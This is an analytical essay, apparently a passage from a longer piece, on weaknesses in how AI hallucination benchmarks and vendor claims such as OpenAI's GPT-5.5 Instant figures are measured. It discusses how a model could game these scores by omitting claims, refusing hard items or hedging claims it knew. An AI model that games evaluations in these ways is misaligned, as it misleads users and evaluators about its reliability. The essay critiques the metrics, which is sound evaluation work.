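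Unlike "I don't know", an omission doesn't show that a fact is missing, so someone who reads the shorter biography has no reason to look for the rest.

Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with twenty has a 64% chance. A developer whose model writes twenty-claim replies can therefore report an error rate of 5% per claim or 64% per reply.

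More reasoning can make this worse by lengthening the reply. *HalluHard* tested models without search at different levels of reasoning, and the table shows the results on its legal questions.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims sampled | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
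| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 did much better with some reasoning than with none, but worse at medium effort than at low. When Opus 4.5 went from low to high effort, the share of its claims that were unsupported barely changed, but it made more claims. Multiplying that share by the number of claims gives roughly 550 unsupported claims at low effort and 650 at high effort, while supported claims rose from about 640 to 800. The real increases were probably larger, because the researchers took at most five claims from each reply.

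They argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each reply keeps models comparable, since a model could otherwise score well by making fewer, less informative claims. Sampling does give each reply about the same weight, but a model can still gain by saying less, because a random sample from a reply with only safe claims contains only safe claims. The ten-fact biography would still score 5% and the fifteen-fact one 23%.

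The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for errors in summaries. It lists each model's hallucination rate, average summary length and answer rate, which here means the share of articles that the model properly summarised. The hallucination rate covers only those articles, so a model could lower it by refusing the difficult ones, but its answer rate would fall too.

Average length is a crude guide to completeness, since a shorter summary can keep every important point. A better test is to list the facts a good reply should contain and count how many appear. Benchmarks that check replies claim by claim often report this count, called recall, together with accuracy. Without a measure of length or recall, a reader can't tell whether a model that answers everything has learned more or learned to say less.

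### Hedges, vaguer answers and clarifying questions

A model can make a doubtful claim less precise instead of leaving it out. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting someone's exact date of birth right, an 80% chance of getting the year right and a 97% chance of getting the decade right. The exact date is worth 1 point to the user, the year alone 0.8 and the decade alone 0.5. The table gives the average score for each reply.

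| Reply | No penalty | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| Year only | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Decade only | 0.49 | 0.40 |

With no penalty, the best reply gives the year, and with a penalty of 3 it gives the decade. Both score higher than an abstention, which scores 0. A partial answer can therefore give the user some of the information that an abstention would leave out, but the higher the penalty, the vaguer the best reply becomes. Most tests give models little incentive to learn to answer this way. AA-Omniscience, for example, gives a partly correct answer 0 points, the same as no answer.

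A hedged answer keeps the precise claim but expresses doubt about it. Hedging helps only if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and hedges 40 of its answers. If 16 of the hedged answers and 54 of the plain ones are right, the plain answers are 90% accurate and the user knows to check the hedged ones. If the model hedges at random, about 70% of each group will be right, and the hedges won't help the user decide which answers to check.

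Yet a test that counts only unhedged errors would reward both models. The first model's unhedged errors fall from 30 to 6, and the second model's fall from 30 to about 18, even though its hedging gives the user no information. *HalluHard* has this weakness. On legal questions, the program that picks out claims skips hedged statements, and the judge doesn't count expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging claims it was unsure of, or even claims it knew.

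Checking whether hedges track accuracy requires comparing the share of hedged answers that are right with the share of plain answers that are right. If the model states probabilities, their calibration can also be tested. Uncorrected confidence scores often fail this test, as happened with the basic filter that Terven and colleagues tried. A phrase such as "I think" can't be more informative than the signal behind it, and the model may also use it out of habit, as s1.1 did with "Wait" in its chains of thought.

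Even when a hedge is accurate, the user still has to check the answer or accept the risk. This works well when checking is quick, though users react to hedges differently. In a long reply, hedging only the doubtful claim, such as a single date, is far more useful than adding a general warning at the end.

Clarifying questions work only when the user has the missing information. In the AbstentionBench question about a dog's dose, the owner can supply the dog's weight, so one more message can produce a correct dose instead of an invented one. Asking the user won't help when a model fails to recall which school a politician attended.

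The extra message also has a small risk. In law, research and medicine, error rates in *HalluHard* rose in later turns, partly because models repeat their earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in the first replies to research questions reappeared later. In programming the rates fell, which the researchers attribute to the conversation narrowing from a broad request to a specific problem. The repeated mistakes suggest that a clarifying question is most useful at the start, before the model has made claims it might repeat.

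### OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.5 Instant

Companies usually change several of these things at once, so an announced reduction in errors may combine their effects. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model in ChatGPT. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The 52.5% figure comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the announcement describes no outside check of either number.

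OpenAI's announcement doesn't give either model's error rate, so the reported reduction could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. It also doesn't give the length or completeness of the replies, the number of claims in them, or how often the models declined to answer. "Fewer hallucinated claims" could mean fewer wrong claims in total or a smaller share of wrong claims among all claims.

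The difference matters because OpenAI also made the replies shorter, describing them as "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance". In the Malay version of its announcement, OpenAI gives an example about a talkative colleague in which the new reply has 30.2% fewer words than the old one. It describes the old reply as more complete, but longer than such a casual question needed.

That is one request for casual advice, and replies about medicine or law may not have shrunk by as much. Suppose they did, and the number of claims also fell by 30.2%. If the 52.5% is the drop in the total number of wrong claims, the share of claims that were wrong would have fallen by only about 32%, since 0.475/0.698 is about 0.68. That would still be a substantial improvement, but part of the headline reduction would have come from saying less. If the 52.5% is instead the drop in the share of claims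 that were wrong, shorter replies wouldn't lower that share automatically, but leaving out doubtful claims would.

Search may account for another part of the gain. OpenAI says the new model is better at deciding when to search the web, but doesn't say whether the models could search during these evaluations. If they could, some of the gain may have required extra search time, which isn't given in the announcement either.

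The 37.3% figure may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their past errors. If the flagged replies came from GPT-5.3 Instant and OpenAI compared the new model with those same replies, some improvement would appear by chance, since even the old model wouldn't repeat every mistake when asked again. Generating new replies from both models would avoid this, and OpenAI may have done so.

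GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is consistent with both figures because it comes from a different version of the model, which answered without search, and has a different denominator.

OpenAI's example of a better answer also shows a danger in shortening replies. A user asks both models to check some algebra that contains a mistake. GPT-5.5 Instant first calls the work correct, then substitutes the solution into the original equation, finds that it fails, and works out the right answer. GPT-5.3 Instant also notices the failure but wrongly concludes that there is no solution. A grader counting claims would mark the better reply's opening as false, and a model trained to be brief might have stopped there, before finding the mistake.
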